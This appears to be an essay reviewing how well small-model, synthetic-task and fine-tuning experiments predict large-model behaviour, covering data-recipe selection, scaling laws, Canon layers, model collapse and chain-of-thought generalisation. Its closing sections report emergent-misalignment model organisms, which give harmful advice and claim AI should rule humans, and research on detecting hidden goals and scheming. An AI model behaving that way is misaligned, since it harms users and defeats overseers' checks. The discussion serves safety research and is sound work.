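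### How often small models pick the right data

To measure decision accuracy directly, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 data recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. They tested the models on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of recipes, the winner was the one with the higher average score over the three seeds at 1 billion parameters.

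Ranking the recipes with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which would do better at full size in about 80% of the 300 pairs, using roughly 2% of the compute of the full-size runs. Some of the roughly 60 wrong predictions were probably for near-ties whose true winner is uncertain, because on most individual tasks, scores for some recipes varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

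Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways to fit scaling laws, and none beat ranking at a single size for the same compute. A fitted curve can reveal a crossover, but the developer has to train several models for each recipe, and small errors in the fit grow as the curve extends. In this study, those drawbacks apparently outweighed the benefit of detecting crossovers.

Even very small models were enough to predict how recipes would rank on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, but almost nothing smaller than the full-size runs worked for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy helped on several tasks. With such measures, decision accuracy passed 80% on five well-known benchmarks, including two for programming, using 0.01% of the target's compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026)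 notes that benchmark accuracy in very small models is noisy or no better than guessing, and that their loss on generic text predicts later scores poorly.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to predict which benchmarks would rank models reliably. They defined signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores divided by the average score, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few training checkpoints (saved copies of the model), also divided by its average. If 25 small models score between 30% and 40% and a typical model's score varies by 0.5 points between checkpoints, the ratio of signal to noise is about 20. If they all score between 30% and 31%, it is about 2.

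The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone was a good guide to it. A developer can calculate the ratio from the small models alone, before training a large one. The ratio accounts for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy, so a benchmark with a good ratio can still have low decision accuracy. Noise also matters for forecasts of the score itself. Heineman and colleagues used smaller models to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 benchmarks, and their errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the larger model's score fluctuated more (a correlation of 0.65).

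### The learning rate can decide the ranking

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every data recipe at a given size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that companies tune the settings to suit their data after choosing it, so the best recipe is the one that does best after tuning.

The best training settings depend on the data. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on a popular web dataset and on a version with more of the repeated text removed. The model trained on the original dataset did better than the other at one common learning rate but worse at a slightly higher one.

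They explain such reversals by looking at a single training step. If the learning rate is $r$, the change in the loss on held-out text is approximately

$$\Delta \ell \approx -r\,(v \cdot g) + \frac{r^2}{2}\,g^{\top} H g$$

where $g$ is the gradient on the training text, $v$ is the gradient on the held-out text and $H$ describes how the held-out loss curves. The first term measures how far a step that helps on one text also helps on the other. The second depends on the square of $r$, so it matters much less when $r$ is tiny. Suppose one dataset changes the loss by $-r + 4r^2$ and another by $-0.8r + r^2$. At $r = 0.01$ the first dataset reduces the loss more, by 0.0096 against 0.0079. At $r = 0.1$ the second does, by 0.07 against 0.06.

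Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training proxy models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual. They tested this on 23 data recipes with three kinds of proxy, of 70 to 125 million parameters, and tuned the larger target model separately for each recipe. The project took more than 20,000 runs. The rank correlation between proxies and target was below 0.75 with standard learning rates, but with the smaller rates it was above 0.92 for all three kinds of proxy.

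If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.75 corresponds to a decision accuracy of about 78%, and 0.92 to about 88%. So the result that Wang and colleagues present as poor is close to the 80% that Magnusson and colleagues present as a strong baseline, although the two studies used different data and targets. The improvement is still useful because it removes nearly half of the wrong decisions. A proxy trained this way is a bad language model, but it only has to rank the datasets correctly. The proof that it will do so covers a much simpler kind of model, and the largest targets had 1 billion parameters.

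### Forecasting one task at a time

Developers often want to forecast a particular ability, such as answering medical questions, not just the loss. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports a scaling law that links the loss to the average score over many tasks, but leaves individual tasks to future work.

Performance on individual tasks proved much harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Lourie and colleagues, re-examined models from earlier projects and found that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. On the others, some scores rose and then fell, some showed no pattern, and some jumped suddenly. Changing the training text, or the text used to measure the loss, could also make a regular trend disappear. The models came from only two projects, which may share some bias, and the paper limits its conclusion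 to current practice. Better measures, like the probabilities that Koh and colleagues used, might raise the share of tasks that scale reliably.

### Tuning small models properly

Other researchers had reported that scaling laws fitted to models of under 100 million parameters were unreliable, and many concluded that small models don't follow regular laws. Lourie and colleagues tested another explanation, that researchers hadn't tuned the small models well enough. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, adjusted the method on models of 67 to 134 million, and tested the predictions at 268 million.

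At each size they tried many configurations, which are combinations of settings such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The middle columns of the table give the chance, calculated from these shares, that a random search finds at least one configuration that good.

| Configurations tried | Chance of a good one at 4 million parameters | Chance at 134 million | Scaling law fitted to the small models |
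|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 73% | Not visible |
| 16 | 73% | 99.5% | Too noisy to estimate |
| 64 | 99.5% | Almost certain | Visible but imprecise |
| 256 | Almost certain | Almost certain | Accurate |

Searching four configurations at the larger size is as likely to succeed as searching 16 at the smaller size. Fitting an accurate scaling law requires searching still more configurations, because errors well below 0.1 bits can change the shape of the curve.

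No other choice mattered as much. Six ways of counting parameters gave similar laws. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the prediction error by 98%, but the law was recognisable without it.

Searching this widely takes less compute than it might seem. If training data grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as more than 60,000 runs at 4 million. Trying 256 configurations at 4 million parameters takes about 1/250 of the compute of that one large run.

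Given this finding, designs that lost earlier comparisons between small models after a search of four or five configurations may have lost because their best settings were harder to find. Poor tuning can also make a design look too good. SMem beat a Transformer until Wang and Liu added warm-up to the training recipe. Nobody has rerun all the earlier studies with 256 configurations, so some designs may have lost for other reasons.

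Long extrapolations are risky even with good tuning. When Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples of runs, the laws agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss $\varepsilon$ varied widely. At very large sizes, $\varepsilon$ makes up most of the loss, so comparing predicted losses there mostly means comparing poor estimates of $\varepsilon$.

Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem in their own case study of where a Transformer should rescale its activations. Pre-norm designs do this before each block of computation, and post-norm designs do it after. Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. Lourie and colleagues trained between 128 and 512 configurations of each design at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Pre-norm was easier to tune and had the better scaling law over the sizes they tested. However, when they allowed each design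 its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm. When they assumed that both designs had the same irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead.

They favour pre-norm because it was easier to tune and because its advantage was clearest where they had data. Those reasons are sensible, but they already knew which design the field had chosen. Someone without that knowledge would have had two extrapolations with opposite answers. A stronger test would apply the method to a question that is still open and then train the large models to check the prediction.

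Lourie and colleagues limit their method to research that keeps the training data fixed. The method ranks designs by loss, on the assumption that models with the same loss have the same abilities. They expect this to hold only when the data stay the same, because models trained on different datasets can reach the same loss with different abilities. The method therefore doesn't apply to the data choices that Magnusson, Wang and their colleagues studied. It also doesn't predict which abilities a large model will have, only which design will reach a given loss with less compute.

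### Canon layers from toy tasks to 8 billion parameters

Allen-Zhu's work on Canon layers is one of the most thorough tests of whether findings from engineered tasks carry over to large models. A Canon layer adds to each token's activations $h_t$ a weighted sum of its own activations and those of the three tokens before it:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

Here $i$ counts back from the current token, the network learns the weights $w_i$, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. Adding these layers throughout a Transformer increases its parameter count by at most 0.15%.

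Allen-Zhu designed five tasks for networks of under 100 million parameters. In one, called Depo, the network reads a shuffled list of links and must output where a chain of, for example, eight links leads, without writing down the steps. The others test how many dependencies a network can trace at once, how many facts it can store, whether it can do arithmetic with stored facts, and how well it handles nested grammar. On Depo, Transformers with Canon layers could follow chains two to four times as long as those without.

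The tasks also led to predictions about linear models, which replace the Transformer's growing cache with a fixed-size memory like the one in Larson's network. Allen-Zhu compared three of them, GLA, GDN and Mamba2. GLA adds new information to a gradually fading memory, while GDN corrects what is already stored using a rule much like Larson's. GLA was the weakest of the three without Canon layers, but with them it matched GDN and beat Mamba2.

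Allen-Zhu saw almost none of this in models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. Allen-Zhu then trained 64 models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The main measure of ability was the average score on 13 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

| Prediction from the small tasks | Result at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters | Status |
|---|---|---|
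| Canon layers improve Transformers | Higher average in all eight matched pairs | Confirmed |
| Canon layers help GLA most, GDN less and Mamba2 least | True in almost every case, though one Mamba2 model lost 2 to 3 points on the MMLU exam questions | Mostly confirmed |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | Average within 0.3 points of GDN at every size and above Mamba2, but GDN kept a 1-point lead on MMLU at 8 billion | Mostly confirmed |
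| Linear models are poor at finding facts in a text | With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the best 8-billion linear model found a stated birth year 68% of the time, against over 97% for Transformers | Confirmed |
| With Canon layers, weaker position encoding helps on longer texts | Better results on longer texts, but the runs changed both features together | Confirmed only for the combination |
| Linear models learn multi-step lookups more slowly than Transformers | Nearly every model was close to guessing | Could not be tested |

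In the multi-step test, which was very simple, the prompt listed the birth years of three people, paired each of them with a new person of the same age without repeating the year, and asked when one of the new people was born. Guessing among the three years gives 33% accuracy. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. Because almost every model was guessing, the runs couldn't show which design learns the skill faster.

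Some findings from the large runs were new. The small tasks had predicted that Canon layers would help, but not by how much. At 8 billion parameters, a Transformer with Canon layers needed about 28% fewer tokens to match the best final MMLU score of one without them. The saving was 25% at 1.3 billion and 32% at 3 billion, so it showed no sign of shrinking as models grew. Allen-Zhu also reports that switching to an output gate that needs less compute improved GLA and GDN, but hasn't published the runs that compared the old and new gates.

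The main result is fairly secure. If Canon layers made no difference and the eight pairs were independent, the chance of Canon models winning all eight would be 1 in 256. The pairs aren't fully independent, because the two at each of the four combinations of size and training length differed only in their learning settings. Counting each combination once raises the chance to 1 in 16. But the worst Canon model also beat the best plain model in all four combinations, by 0.6 to 1.3 points, and Canon models led on all six summary measures.

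The small study's version history doesn't establish that its predictions about GDN came before the large runs. Allen-Zhu published the first version in May 2025, before releasing the large Transformers that July, but added the GDN experiments in a later version.

### Are synthetic tasks the better instrument?

Allen-Zhu set out to check the small tasks against ordinary training and ended by arguing that the small tasks are the better way to tell designs apart. The argument runs as follows:

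1. An experiment can compare designs on a skill only if some of the models learn it and the test measures it.
2. Ordinary training often fails this condition. Standard benchmarks missed the difference in finding facts, and almost no model learned the two-step lookup.
3. Larger runs only postpone the problem, because a model big enough for two steps would probably still fail at three.
4. Synthetic tasks contain enough examples for small networks to learn the skill, and each run costs 100 to 1,000 times less.
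5. Researchers should therefore compare designs on synthetic tasks wherever ordinary runs can't reveal a difference.

The first two steps are well supported. With Canon layers, GLA and GDN beat the Transformers on the benchmark average at every size, but they were much worse at finding a birth year stated a few pages earlier, a serious weakness that the average didn't show.

This result also raises a problem for Lourie and colleagues' method. At 8 billion parameters, every linear model had a lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the plain Transformer but found facts less reliably, even with only 500 tokens of unrelated text. So a lower loss didn't guarantee better abilities, even among models trained on the same data. The result doesn't directly refute the method, because the perplexity came from a separate test text, not the training data. Still, anyone who compares very different designs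 by loss should test retrieval separately.

The last step of Allen-Zhu's argument is weaker. A synthetic task can show that one design learns that task faster, but it doesn't by itself show that the difference matters in a model trained on ordinary text. The large runs couldn't show whether it does for multi-step lookups. The confirmed predictions give some reason to trust the untested one, but most of them concern mixing information between neighbouring tokens, so they amount to fewer than five independent successes.

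Another risk is that no result could count as evidence against the synthetic tasks. When the 1.3-billion-parameter models showed no clear gain, Allen-Zhu attributed this to an insensitive experiment, and the larger runs confirmed that explanation for Canon layers. But a useless module would also have shown no clear gain. To make a prediction testable, a researcher needs to state in advance how large the effect should be and at what model size and amount of data it should become visible.

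*Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) used even less compute for such tasks. It tested 24 designs on 16 synthetic tasks, using networks of 150,000 to 200,000 parameters. The 1,152 runs took about 134 hours on one consumer graphics card. Transformers did well at recall and copying but scored near zero on tasks that require tracking a changing state, such as keeping a running total. Older recurrent networks, including LSTMs, did much better on the state-tracking tasks.

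The tasks are useful for finding a new design's weaknesses, but Zuhri and colleagues didn't compare the results with larger models, so the tasks' decision accuracy is unknown. They also tried only three learning rates for each combination of design and task. Small models are sensitive to tuning, so some low scores may reflect poor settings. The two projects also disagree about which tasks are worth using. Allen-Zhu avoids simple recall and copying tasks, arguing that shallow networks can solve them.

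In *Tasklets*, designs with a correcting memory like GDN's did better at recall than those with simpler updates. In Allen-Zhu's large runs, GDN had no consistent advantage over GLA at finding birth years once both had Canon layers. The tasks were different, but another possible reason for the discrepancy is that a correcting memory partly does what Canon layers do. If so, a comparison without Canon layers may attribute an advantage to the wrong part of the design.

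### Synthetic pre-pretraining

A small study can also predict an effect correctly but give the wrong explanation for it. In synthetic pre-pretraining, researchers briefly train a new network on artificial sequences before training it on ordinary text. A common choice is a language of interleaved brackets, such as "( [ ( ] ) )". In earlier studies, with at most 1 billion parameters and fewer than 2 billion tokens of text, researchers found that this made later training more efficient. They attributed the gain to the brackets giving the network a head start on grammar, which also has nested structure.

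Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested both the effect and the explanation in larger models. They first trained models of 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on four mixtures of text, with 21 billion tokens each. The brackets took up only the first 500 steps. The average score on ten benchmarks rose by at least 0.6 points in nine of the twelve combinations of size and mixture. A control group spent those 500 steps on ordinary text and gained almost nothing, so the benefit didn't come from the extra training.

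The effect also persisted with longer training. At 3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gain was 1.6 points on one mixture and 1.2 on another. On the second mixture, a model with pre-pretraining scored higher after 63 billion tokens than the plain model did after 84 billion, saving at least 21 billion tokens. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain was smaller, at 0.6 points, but positive at all four measurements.

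The results gave much less support to the grammar explanation. If it were right, the brackets should have improved the models' ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues called a gain stable if it was larger than its own variation over the second half of training. The gain was stable in ten of the twelve combinations for the benchmark average, but in only one for the grammar test. By contrast, the models improved in all twelve combinations at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text, and that gain was stable in seven.

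They then replaced the brackets with other tasks at 3 billion parameters. A task with no grammar, in which the network predicts a changing grid of cells, raised the benchmark average by 1.2 points, close to the 1.3 points from brackets. Training the network to remove duplicates from a list lowered it by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that pre-pretraining helps when the task makes the network look up a specific earlier position. The network has to do this to match a bracket or update a cell, but to remove duplicates it only needs to keep track of which items have already appeared.

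This explanation fits better, but Yamaguchi and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results, and only one of their tasks tests what happens without such lookups. Most configurations had a single run, so "stable" describes variation within a run, not between seeds. Some of their data also fit the explanation poorly. At 7 billion parameters, the benchmark average was already higher after 21 and 42 billion tokens, when the models were no better at repeating the nouns. On one text mixture at 3 billion parameters, the models repeated nouns slightly better but gained nothing on the benchmarks.

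A developer can use the bracket task without knowing why it works, but the explanation matters for designing a better task. Researchers who believed the grammar account had already made the brackets more like human language, and in these tests that version gained 0.9 points, less than the plain brackets. The lookup account implies a different approach, and a good way to test it would be a new task that requires many lookups but has no nested structure.

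## When the engineered condition differs from ordinary use

A module can help at every model size and still do almost nothing for users if they rarely ask the kind of question it helps with. In an engineered experiment, the researchers choose the questions, the training data and the instructions, and any of these can differ from ordinary use. A short calculation can sometimes correct for the difference, but only if the experiment measured the quantities required.

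### Re-weighting an effect

Pearl and Bareinboim, in *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations* (2014), worked out when researchers can carry an experimental result from one population to another. Their first example is a trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall effect there may differ. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the result for New York is

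$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here $x$ is the treatment, $y$ the outcome and $z$ the age group, and the asterisk marks New York. The notation $do(x)$ means the experimenters assign the treatment instead of letting people choose it. The formula multiplies the Los Angeles result for each age group by the share of New Yorkers in that group and adds up the products.

In tests of neural networks, $z$ can be the type of question. Suppose a module raises accuracy by 30 points on questions that require looking up a fact from earlier in the text and has no effect on other questions. In a test where half the questions are lookup questions, the overall gain is 0.5 × 30 = 15 points. If 4% of users' questions are lookup questions, the gain in ordinary use is 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 points. Both figures are correct, but a developer deciding whether to add the module needs the figure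 for ordinary use.

The gain in ordinary use is also easier to erase. It falls to zero if the module lowers accuracy on all other questions by 1.25 points. In the test, the same loss would only reduce the gain from 15 points to 14.4, which a researcher might not notice. Anyone who plans to re-weight a result therefore needs precise measurements on the common types of question, including those the module was never meant to help with.

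The calculation depends on four assumptions:

1. The effect on each type of question is the same in the test as in ordinary use.
2. The researcher knows how common each type is in ordinary use.
3. The experiment included every type that occurs there.
4. The change under study doesn't itself alter which type a case belongs to.

Pearl and Bareinboim show how the first assumption can fail when $z$ is only a proxy for the variable that determines the response. Suppose age determines how people respond to the treatment, but the trial recorded their language skills and not their age. If New York and Los Angeles have the same age distribution but New Yorkers learn the language younger, the treatment has the same effect in both cities even though language skills differ. Re-weighting by skill would then introduce an error.

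The same thing could happen if a researcher sorted questions by length. Suppose every long question in the test is a lookup, so the gain on long questions is 30 points. If 40% of users' questions are long, re-weighting by length predicts a gain of 12 points. But if only 10% of users' long questions are lookups, the true gain is still 1.2 points.

In another of their examples, the treatment changes $z$, a biological marker, which breaks the fourth assumption. A researcher who grouped results by the length of the model's answers would have the same problem if the module made answers longer, because the share of long answers before the change would then be the wrong weight.

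Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because a list of threats looks prudent and a stated assumption invites criticism. The four assumptions let us calculate the figure of 1.2 points, which a warning that results "may not generalise" would not, and a critic can check each one.

### Model collapse

Re-weighting can't help if the experiment left out the condition that matters, as happened in a well-known study of AI models trained on text from earlier models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues took a pre-trained language model with 125 million parameters and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further, on Wikipedia articles. They used the model to generate a new dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and after several generations the models produced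 nonsense. They concluded that indiscriminate training on generated text causes irreversible defects, known as model collapse.

In the main version of the experiment, each new dataset completely replaced the one before. In another version, every generation kept 10% of the original text, and the models got only slightly worse. Old text mostly stays on the internet when new text appears, so replacing everything is unusual.

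A simple case shows why replacement matters so much. Suppose the first "model" is just an estimate of an average, made from $n$ real measurements whose spread $\sigma$ is known. Its expected squared error is $\sigma^2/n$. The model then generates $n$ artificial measurements around its own estimate, and the next model estimates the average from those. Each generation adds a fresh error of the same size, so after $t$ generations

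$$\text{error}_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,t$$

If each model instead uses all the measurements so far, real and artificial, the newest batch makes up only a share $1/t$ of the data. Its error moves the estimate by only $1/t$ as much, and squaring gives

$$\text{error}_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{i^2} < 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The table gives these errors as multiples of the first model's error. The last column shows the error the model could have achieved if all the accumulated data had been real.

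| Generation | Replace | Accumulate | Same amount of real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur when synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data, so the danger may be less dire than people had thought. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), other researchers have since disputed this. Some found that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, and others found that accumulation only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulating synthetic data still produces a worse final model than training only on real data.

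Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* defines it as an error that grows without limit, and distinguishes this from at least three related problems, such as a model producing only a few kinds of output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses the word for any decline in performance as models train on more synthetic data, and reports that even a small proportion of such data can cause it. In the simple case above, accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit, but by generation 100 the error is more than 160 times what the same amount of real data would have given. Under the broader definition, that could still count as collapse.

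Accumulation is also an idealisation, because people keep writing new text and developers filter what they collect. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which regularly adding new real data prevented collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* leaves new real data and human filtering to future experiments. The original result still holds when each model is trained only on the output of the previous one. It could not be extended to the future of the internet because of this replacement rule, and using a larger model under the same rule would not have fixed the problem.

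### A mirage in the alphabet

The next dispute concerns chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that reason this way can handle problems unlike those in their training data. To control that data, they trained their own models from scratch on letter puzzles.

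The puzzles mainly use two operations. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A typical problem gives four letters and two operations, and the model has to write the result of the first operation, then the final answer. In one experiment, the models trained on three of the four possible pairs (F1 then F1, F1 then F2, F2 then F1) and had to solve the fourth (F2 then F2).

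| Test | Whole solution correct |
|---|---|
| Pairs seen in training | 100% |
| New pair, with both operations seen in training | 0.01% |
| New pair, with one operation never seen | 0% |
| New pair, with neither operation seen | 0% |

On the fourth pair, the models wrote the intermediate step correctly every time and then gave the wrong answer. In another test, models trained only on F1 then F2 were given F2 then F1. They wrote the wrong steps but still reached the right answer, because the order of these two operations does not affect the result. Models trained on four-letter strings failed completely on strings of three or five letters. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that depends on patterns in the training data and is not genuine logical inference.

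In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that the models were too small and the task was unsuitable. A network of about 600,000 parameters may be able to apply operations in order but not to break them down and recombine them. The letter puzzles have only one path to follow, whereas large reasoning models work in ordinary language and often write "wait" and try another approach. Goedecke also objects that the paper compares models with an ideal reasoner and never with people, who do worse outside their own field too.

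A later version of the paper partly answers the point about size. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and found the same pattern throughout. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which solved 8.52% and 0.01% of the new pairs. But the fine-tuning used 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples of a very narrow task. Afterwards, models trained on two-step problems could not solve even one-step problems. The result shows how large models behave after heavy training on one kind of puzzle, but not how well they normally reason.

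A more serious problem is that the training data were too limited to distinguish the intended rule from a wrong one. The only examples were F1–F1, F1–F2 and F2–F1, so every problem that began with F2 ended with F1. A network that learned "if the problem starts with F2, finish with F1" would score 100% in training and fail on F2–F2.

Zhao and colleagues also support their conclusion with a theorem about a model's expected loss on new problems:

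$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible loss, $n$ is the number of training examples, and the inequality holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. $\Delta$ measures the difference between training and test problems on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem gives an upper limit on the loss, so it can guarantee that a model will do well but not that it will do badly. When the test problems never occur in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the limit is at least $2B$, twice the largest possible loss.

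### The same kind of puzzle with better training data

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) got a very different result on a similar task in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, to apply five operations (such as reversing a string or removing duplicates) to strings of six symbols. They then tested it on longer chains of operations than it had trained on. The figures are averages over three seeds.

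| Training examples | 3 steps, with chain of thought | 9 steps, with chain of thought | 9 steps, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 91.8% | 22.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 steps | 99.3% | 79.3% | 5.1% |
| 3 and 5 steps | 100% | 90.4% | 5.7% |

After seeing only about 1,660 three-step examples, the model solved 79% of the nine-step problems. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues taught one of the operations only in single-step examples. Accuracy on nine-step problems was still between 67% and 87%, depending on which operation was restricted. However, the model is less reliable per step on longer chains. If its reliability per step stayed the same, 99.3% accuracy at three steps would mean about 98% at nine.

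The two studies differ in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Pretraining alone doesn't explain the difference, because the pretrained models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned also failed. The more likely causes are the variety of the examples (five operations against two) and the far lighter fine-tuning. The effect of variety could be tested by training one model on the letter puzzles with two, three, five and ten operations while holding everything else fixed.

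Other results point to the training data. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a Transformer trained on problems of at most four steps solved problems of up to eleven. *Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on problems with three to five parts. The model improved a lot if its earlier training had included two-part problems, and not at all if that training had covered the parts only separately. The paper notes a tension with the finding by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

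The letter puzzles still support the narrower conclusion that Transformers can solve familiar problems perfectly without learning operations they can recombine. They also illustrate that a model's written steps can be inconsistent with its answer. The researcher Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point about large reasoning models in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), that writing out the steps improves accuracy but the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model. The narrow training data weakens the claim about reasoning in general more than the small size of the models does.

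### Fine-tuning in place of pre-training

Even an experiment on a full-sized model can use the wrong procedure. To test whether a language model would reveal private text from its pre-training data, researchers would ideally pre-train the model twice, once with the text and once without. That costs far too much, so they usually fine-tune a finished model on the text and see how much an attacker can recover.

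König and colleagues argue, from a review of earlier studies, that fine-tuning experiments overstate how much a model leaks from its pre-training data. During fine-tuning, a model typically trains on the same text several times, and repetition makes leakage worse. During pre-training, it often trains on a document only once and tends to forget examples from early in the run. A developer who relied on the fine-tuning result might accept a worse model in exchange for unnecessary privacy protection.

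In the notation for recipe-specific effects, let $a$ be pre-training on the private text and $a'$ fine-tuning on it. The experiment answers the original question only if

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \tau(a', y; \psi)$$

The recipe $\psi$ is the same in the experiment and in ordinary use, because the researchers used the model they care about. But they changed the treatment, so this is a failure of construct validity. Re-weighting the texts wouldn't help, since none of the texts in the experiment received the treatment of interest.

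The fine-tuning result is still useful in two situations. If repeated fine-tuning leaks almost nothing, a single pass in pre-training probably leaks even less. And if a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own records, it is using the same procedure as the experiment, so the result may be about right for that hospital.

Planting test texts in a real pre-training run comes closer to ordinary use. Researchers take a set of specially written texts, add a random subset to the training data, and later check whether the model treats that subset differently from the rest. This needs only one run. König and colleagues warn that the texts all affect the same parameters, so training on one may change how the model responds to another, and that planting them can reduce the model's accuracy.

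### Models trained to misbehave

Safety researchers also use fine-tuning to study kinds of misbehaviour that ordinary models seldom show. They train a model to misbehave and study it as a substitute, calling it a model organism after the mice and flies that biologists study.

In the best-known experiment, from February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving harmful advice and writing that AI should rule over humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, while the original model gave almost no misaligned answers. On a larger set of questions that they had fixed in advance,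 the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. As with the lookup module, the overall figure depends on the mix of questions.

As a good control, the researchers trained another model on the same kind of insecure code, but in examples where the user requested it for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. So the insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the effect, which also depended on the context in which the assistant wrote it.

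Later in 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the effect in much smaller models, with as few as half a billion parameters. They trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Some gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining almost perfectly coherent. The effect therefore appears across a wide range of model sizes, and the small models need little enough computing power for researchers to study them in detail. But all these models learned from datasets of almost nothing but bad behaviour, which no developer would choose for a product.

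That kind of training leaves traces of its subject matter in a model's activations. In October 2025, Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues ran fine-tuned models and the originals on random, unrelated text, and subtracted the originals' activations from those of the fine-tuned models on the first few tokens. When they added this difference back while a fine-tuned model was writing, it produced text that resembled its fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of this trace.

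The difference between engineered and ordinary conditions matters most for research on detecting misbehaviour. Suppose a team trains a model to have a hidden goal, making it a "model organism", and finds that a new detector flags the model every time. The detector may be responding to traces of the narrow training, which a model that acquired the same goal during ordinary training might not have. The team should repeat the test on a model organism trained mostly on ordinary data, and on a model fine-tuned just as narrowly on something harmless. If the detector also flags the harmless model, it is detecting the fine-tuning.

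### Lessons from ape language

Other researchers leave the model's parameters alone and create the unusual condition in the prompt. They look for scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals the developers don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares this work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

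The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers collected many such stories, but they didn't work out how often an apt combination would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. In his longest "sentence", of 16 signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange.

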